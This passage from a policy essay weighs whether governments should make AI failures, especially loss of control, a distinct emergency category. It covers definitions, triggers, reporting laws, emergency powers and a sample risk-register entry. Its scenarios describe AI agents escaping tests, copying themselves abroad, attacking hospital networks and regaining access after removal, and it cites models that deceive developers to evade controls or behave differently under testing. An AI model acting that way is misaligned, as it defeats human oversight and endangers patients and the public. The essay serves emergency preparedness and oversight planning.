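Making the category as general as possible doesn't solve this. By 2019, the Welsh Government's main risk register no longer mentioned pandemic influenza and grouped all civil emergencies under the phrase "disruption event". Andrew Goodall, later the government's most senior official, told the inquiry that the risks had been "too generalised" and had probably given false reassurance. An entry called "AI incident" could easily have the same effect. A hospital manager reading it would not know whether to buy paper forms, find the developer's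 phone number or train staff to work without the model.

Several specific scenarios under one owner would avoid both problems, but they take staff time, which Hammond's team said it lacked. A government short of staff time might therefore gain more by testing its existing cyber and health plans against two or three different AI failures than by creating a special declaration. For loss of control, where those plans are weakest, someone would first have to be put in charge of writing the scenario.

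## What a new AI category would require

Whoever is assigned to plan for loss of control could write a scenario in a few weeks. A working category also needs a definition, a severity threshold, a trigger, a lead agency, a reporting channel, technical experts, legal powers, money, exercises and a review date. Some of these mostly require careful drafting. The trigger and the legal powers are harder, because officials may have to act before they know whether AI is involved.

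### A definition

A useful definition has to require both that AI is a main cause and that there is serious disruption or a credible threat of it. Defining the category only by its effects would add nothing, since blackouts and hospital shutdowns already have plans. The disruption requirement is needed to exclude minor errors, such as an office chatbot booking the wrong meeting room, which a definition based only on cause would include.

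Drafters then have to decide which AI systems to cover. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), covers only loss of control. It defines this as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. That definition would include an agent that escapes from a test and attacks hospitals, but not a specialised controller that blacks out a city, because the controller isn't general-purpose.

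Officials have no agreed definition to adopt, even for loss of control. The term appears in California's AI safety law, a US Senate bill and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) warns that policymakers lack a shared understanding of what it means. Somani and colleagues want governments to agree on a definition and on criteria for detecting cases.

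The remaining choice is whether to include misuse, as the OECD does in its definition of an AI disaster. Excluding it leaves criminal cases to the police and makes loss records easier to interpret. But responders often can't tell a runaway AI agent from a hacker on the first day. Fire brigades face the same problem with arson, and they put out the fire before anyone determines who started it. An AI plan could likewise take effect when responders suspect an AI failure, and the case could pass to investigators if it turns out to be a crime.

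### A severity threshold

California's and New York's AI safety laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. This high threshold may be reasonable for deciding which dangers a developer must study, but it would be a poor trigger for an emergency response because officials would have to wait for the casualties or guess how many there would be.

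An AI agent that escapes but does no damage would not show up in a count of deaths. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers another measure, a scale of warning levels from 0 (normal operation) to 5. At level 3, several incidents in everyday use show the same pattern. The signs of level 4 include widespread incidents, strategic concealment by the AI system and measurable harm. At level 5, the means of control have failed and corrective measures don't work.

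The scale counts incidents in "production", meaning everyday use. Most of the 2026 breaches began in tests but reached real organisations, so they don't fit the scale well. Planners could fix this by counting any incident that affects an outsider.

Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and AI companies' safety frameworks differ on when to escalate. One workable approach is to set a low threshold for investigating and a much higher one for using emergency powers. Each could be met by the harm done or by the degree of control lost.

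### A trigger that works before anyone knows the cause

If officials had to prove that AI was responsible before activating the AI plan, they would often activate it too late. They can avoid this by setting one trigger for an investigation and another for using powers against an AI company.

An investigation would be triggered by observable events, such as three essential services in different areas reporting the same unexplained digital failure within 24 hours. Officials would then set up a joint call, ask the major AI developers to search their logs and tell similar organisations to get their manual procedures ready. They wouldn't need to blame AI publicly. The outages of November 2026, which AI didn't cause, might have led to such a call, but the false alarm would have taken only an evening of some engineers' time.

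The trigger for emergency powers would require evidence about the cause. A developer might recognise its agents' activity in its own logs, or independent investigators might find traces of the agents on a victim's network. Drafters could require only reasonable grounds for belief, because gathering proof good enough for a trial might take months.

Some warnings will come before any damage. Somani and colleagues note that detection relies on tests before release and monitoring by developers, with limited outside checks. Models may behave differently in tests than in use, and once a developer has published a model, nobody may be monitoring modified copies of it. They recommend channels through which AI company employees can raise concerns, legal protection for those who do, and tracking of computing resources. A credible warning should therefore trigger an investigation whether it comes from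 the developer, an employee, an auditor or a victim.

### A lead agency

California sends AI incident reports to its disaster agency, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), while New York has chosen its financial regulator to receive them. A disaster agency has a control room and knows how to move generators, but few of its staff can interpret a model's logs. A regulator may learn a lot about the companies but have no staff on duty at night.

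Putting a cyber agency in charge of AI failures would be a compromise. California may be moving towards this, since developers find the state's AI reporting rules on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The agency would still need instructions for failures that involve no break-in, such as misdirected ambulances.

Planners could also handle AI failures as Britain handles space weather, with an AI institute or science department monitoring the hazard and each sector's department leading its own response. They would have to specify who takes over if several sectors fail together. The United States is further from settling this, since CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found that the White House's AI action plan left questions about legal authority and implementation unresolved.

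The lead also needs contacts abroad, because the developer and the victims may be in different countries. Chatham House, a British think tank on international affairs, suggests using institutions that can act without a new treaty. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to AI-related shocks, and the UN's office for digital technologies could write protocols for cross-border incidents. A government could start smaller, with a list of duty officers in other countries who have agreed to take its calls.

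### A reporting channel

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect a year later. Both cover developers of "frontier" models, which the laws define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and California's list is very similar:

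- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), changes them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
- loss of control of a model causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

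The EU AI Act sets separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models and for "high-risk" systems. High-risk systems include AI used as a safety component in power and water supply and AI that dispatches emergency services.

| Law | What companies must report | To whom | Usual deadline | Urgent cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | Cal OES | 15 days after discovery | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if death or serious injury is imminent |
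| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that one has occurred | Same as California |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; up to 15 days under a voluntary code | 2 days under the code for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
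| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, once the rules for them take effect | Serious incidents | The market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened | 15 days | 10 days for a death, 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |

California's law did not require a report of the attack on Hugging Face, the clearest warning of 2026. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a state hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold," according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Nobody had died or been injured. New York's law has similar definitions, so it probably would not have required a report either. The EU's voluntary code is a better fit because developers report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models within five days, though it is less clear that the code covers an internal prototype.

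An emergency category would therefore need to make near misses reportable. OpenAI has proposed part of this. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's August 2026 request that the law require monitoring models, during training and testing, for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information.

When the period for reporting an incident starts matters more than how long it is. New York's rule is the better model because a developer with good reason to suspect an incident can't wait until it is certain. In November, a panel convened by California's governor recommended cutting the state's 15-day deadline to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A shorter deadline would have reduced the four weeks OpenAI took to tell Australia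 about the Medicare breach after recording it, but not the nearly eight weeks before OpenAI recorded it.

A category meant for emergencies should require the office that receives reports to warn organisations at risk, even if it keeps the developer's secrets. California's reporting section, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, says that officials "may" send reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies, and New York's wording is similarly permissive. Both states exempt the reports from public-records laws, and LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that it is unclear what consequences a report will have. A hospital that uses the model described in a report might therefore not learn of the problem.

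The two state laws also leave out smaller, specialised systems. If a dispatch model trained with far less computing power failed and left a dozen ambulance services without dispatch, no one would have to report it to either office. The European rules for high-risk systems would cover that failure if someone died or suffered serious harm. But for infrastructure they use the same "irreversible" test as the OECD, which a two-day blackout might not meet.

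Not everyone favors mandatory reporting. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) describes a survey from January and February 2025 in which 24 American experts judged 11 types of legal and policy measure over three rounds. The experts rated incentives to find and disclose risks, along with voluntary standards, as the most promising, and mandatory audits and mandatory safety standards as among the least. They answered before the breaches of 2026, which may have changed some minds. Their preference for incentives still suggests that it would be sensible to also protect companies from some penalties if they report a near miss quickly and fully.

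### Access to technical experts

A duty officer who receives an incident report at night needs someone who can interpret it. New York will require each large developer to name three contacts who can take questions from officials. Named contacts are more useful than a general enquiries address, but they work for the company under suspicion.

California's panel proposes licensing independent auditors and giving them continuing access to the models. In an emergency, the state could then call on auditors who already knew the system, which would save days. But Rif Saurous, who works for the testing organisation METR, told a state hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies because they want to keep working with those companies. The panel suggests that state officials might assign auditors to companies, which would remove some of that pressure.

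Planners should also settle practical questions in advance, such as who pays for an auditor's night shift, whether the auditor can see a victim's medical records, and which AI models investigators may use without safety filters blocking their work, as happened to Hugging Face.

### Powers, and how to limit them

Officials will usually need something milder than a shutdown. They might require a developer to search its logs, block one group of accounts, disable a model's use of certain tools, or suspend the model for one type of customer. If officials could only shut a model down completely, that power would be hard to use when thousands of clinics relied on the model.

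The California panel's proposal is the most developed so far. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials could order a model shut down if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing control. The order would take effect immediately, and the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger passed. Cal OES would then investigate and update its guidance. None of this is law yet, although Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reports that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly.

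The panel also wants developers to demonstrate that they can shut their models down. A legal order to shut down a model is of little use if the company has never tried doing so. Even a successful shutdown may come too late. Somani and colleagues warn that containment could fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it.

The strongest objection to emergency powers is that officials might abuse them. In October 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that fear of catastrophic AI could make it normal for officials to claim emergency powers before any emergency happens. Many American states wrote their emergency laws for floods, fires and enemy attacks, but the laws often define a disaster broadly enough to cover any "man-made" threat to life or property. A declaration may let a governor suspend regulations, restrict movement and take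 over private property. A governor worried about a new AI model could try to use these powers against a company that had harmed nobody.

Cato recalls what happened after governors used such powers for long periods during COVID-19. Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely, and Pennsylvania's voters limited declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extends them. Both changes came after the powers had been used. Cato would write the limits for AI in advance:

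- A declaration should require objective, verifiable findings, for example from a technical body independent of the company involved. Public anxiety or a company's own unchecked warning would not be enough.
- It should lapse unless the legislature approves it within a short period, such as 14 days.
- It should expire after a fixed time, and each renewal should need a new vote and new evidence.
- The law should list which powers apply to AI incidents and exclude the most sweeping ones, such as taking over property or suspending unrelated laws.

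Broad emergency laws can already cover AI failures, but Cato regards that breadth as the danger, which complicates the case for relying on existing categories. A specific AI category could restrict officials more than a general law does, provided it replaced their general powers over AI companies rather than adding to them.

Most of Cato's limits fit easily into the two triggers. Officials could open shelters, move patients and ask developers for help on the first day without a finding about AI. They would need the independent finding only before ordering a company to do something. If people might die while the technical body deliberated, the law could allow a temporary order, perhaps for 48 hours, that would lapse unless the body confirmed the grounds for it.

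Legislative approval would be harder to get in some places. The Texas legislature normally meets for 140 days every two years, so between regular sessions the governor would have to call a special session or let the declaration lapse. Britain already has comparable limits. Emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act expire after 30 days, or sooner if Parliament doesn't approve them within a week of receiving them.

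Requiring an independent finding would also make it harder to act on early warnings. If an agent has escaped but caused no damage, experts may disagree about how dangerous it is, and a strict evidence rule would tend to delay action. Drafters can reduce, though not remove, this conflict between acting early and preventing abuse by making the first available powers mild, such as an order to preserve and search logs.

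### Money, exercises and staff time

New York offers a better funding model than the federal cyber fund, which covers only technical work. Large developers, rather than taxpayers, will share the cost of the office that receives their reports, but that money won't pay for disaster response. To fund response, legislators could look at the US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which uses a tax on oil to pay for clean-ups quickly and tries to recover the cost from whoever caused the spill.

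Exercises need to include AI developers as well as officials. The Institute for Security and Technology ran two tabletop exercises in April and June 2025 on an urgent loss of control at an AI company. The institute writes in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* that the exercises showed monitoring and response lagged well behind what models could do. Somani and colleagues recommend that developers set out clear steps for escalation and practise them regularly. Hospitals and councils need a different exercise, such as running for a morning without one of their AI systems.

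State disaster agencies may not have the staff to take on much more. A FEMA report found them "typically understaffed and underfunded", according to Common Dreams' *'Batshit Insane'*. Eric Holdeman, a former county emergency manager, says many states have "minuscule" emergency offices. The head of FEMA has also told states to prepare to handle most disasters without federal help.

A new category could make this worse. The United States has about 3,100 counties. If each spent two weeks of one person's time writing an AI plan, the total would be about 120 person-years of work, not counting exercises. Much of that work would duplicate the same few pages, and some of the time would be taken from planning for floods and heatwaves, which kill people every year.

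National or state officials should do the specialised work once. They could write the scenario, keep the developers' contact details and arrange for auditors to be on call. A county would then only need to know which of its essential services depend on AI, how to switch the AI off and who can do the work without it. If local agencies have to write a full plan, the effort probably outweighs the benefit, given the record of AI failures so far.

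A review date would stop the category from outliving its usefulness. Because AI changes quickly, planners could review the category every year and after every activation. Reviewers could use California's anonymised incident summaries, due each year from January 2027, and New York's, due from 2028. The law could also make the special powers expire after three years unless legislators renewed them. If no failure had required those powers by then, planners could merge the category into the cyber plan, much as the UN's editors merged the tsunami profiles.

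### A model entry for a risk register

The entry below is an illustration that no government has adopted. Its figures are planning assumptions, not forecasts. The entry uses British institutions because Britain's register already has a place for such scenarios.

| Part | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Title | AI agents outside their developer's control disrupt health services |
| Reasonable worst case | Agents escape from a test and copy themselves to rented computers in several countries. They enter the networks of 40 hospitals and three ambulance services. Staff lose patient records and automated dispatch for six days. The agents regain access to some networks after staff remove them. Nobody confirms the cause for 48 hours. |
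| Variation to test | A faulty update makes the hospitals' shared triage model put urgent patients at the back of the queue. There is no intruder. |
| Likelihood | Not yet estimated; reviewed every year |
| Threshold for investigation | Three essential services in different areas report the same unexplained digital failure within 24 hours, or officials receive a credible warning of an escaped agent |
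| Threshold for emergency powers | Existing powers are not enough, and an independent technical panel has reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system is causing or threatening serious harm |
| Lead | The science department monitors the risk. The health department leads the response. The Cabinet Office takes over if three or more sectors are affected. |
| First two hours | Hospitals and ambulance services switch to paper and radio. The health department opens a joint call with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). |
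| By hour six | The AI Security Institute asks major developers to search their logs. The NCSC warns other hospitals. Officials tell the public which services are open, without guessing at the cause. |
| By hour 24 | The technical panel gives a first view. Officials contact their counterparts in any country where the agents may be running. Lawyers prepare the narrowest order that would help. |
| End of the response | Hospitals reconnect in stages after independent checks. Monitoring continues for 30 days. |
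| Review | Every 12 months and after each use |

The variation is meant to keep hospitals from preparing only for intruders. The blank likelihood is a weakness, but with no comparable event to draw on, even a wide range would be close to a guess. The impact figures are more useful. A hospital manager can check whether the wards have enough paper forms for six days, and an ambulance service can find out how many calls it could handle by radio.

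### A lighter AI annex

A government could leave its register unchanged and add a short annex on AI failures to its cyber or general emergency plan. The annex would include some features of the full category but not the most expensive ones.

| Part | Full category | AI annex |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | A separate, scored entry | AI variations of existing cyber and power-cut scenarios |
| Trigger | Separate triggers for investigation and powers | The main plan's trigger, plus a reminder to check whether AI is involved |
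| Lead agency | A named body monitors AI risks all year | The main plan's lead agency |
| Contacts and equipment | A national list of models that essential services share | Each organisation's list of AI systems, how to disconnect them and whom to call at night |
| Powers over developers | Limited orders set out in law | None beyond existing law and contracts |
| Money | A levy or dedicated fund | Existing budgets |
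| Exercises | A yearly national exercise with AI developers | An AI fault added to an exercise that was already planned |
| Reconnection | Independent checks required | The same checks recommended |

The annex would suit most failures so far, and officials could write it without new legislation. It would also add little work for overworked local agencies. A county that had planned an exercise on a winter power cut could add one complication, in which the grid's AI controller keeps disconnecting repaired lines, and learn whether the power company knows how to run the grid without the controller.

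It would help much less with an escaped agent that had not yet done any damage, because the main plan might not start and the developer could refuse to cooperate. A company's contract with a hospital might cover support during an outage, but it is unlikely to give the hospital a say over a model running in somebody else's data centre.

Governments can fill part of that gap without creating a new class of disaster. They can put reporting duties and shutdown powers into laws that regulate AI companies, as California's panel proposes, and use the annex to explain to responders how to use them. Somebody would still have to write the loss-of-control scenario and rehearse it with the developers, and an annex to a general plan would not guarantee that this happens.
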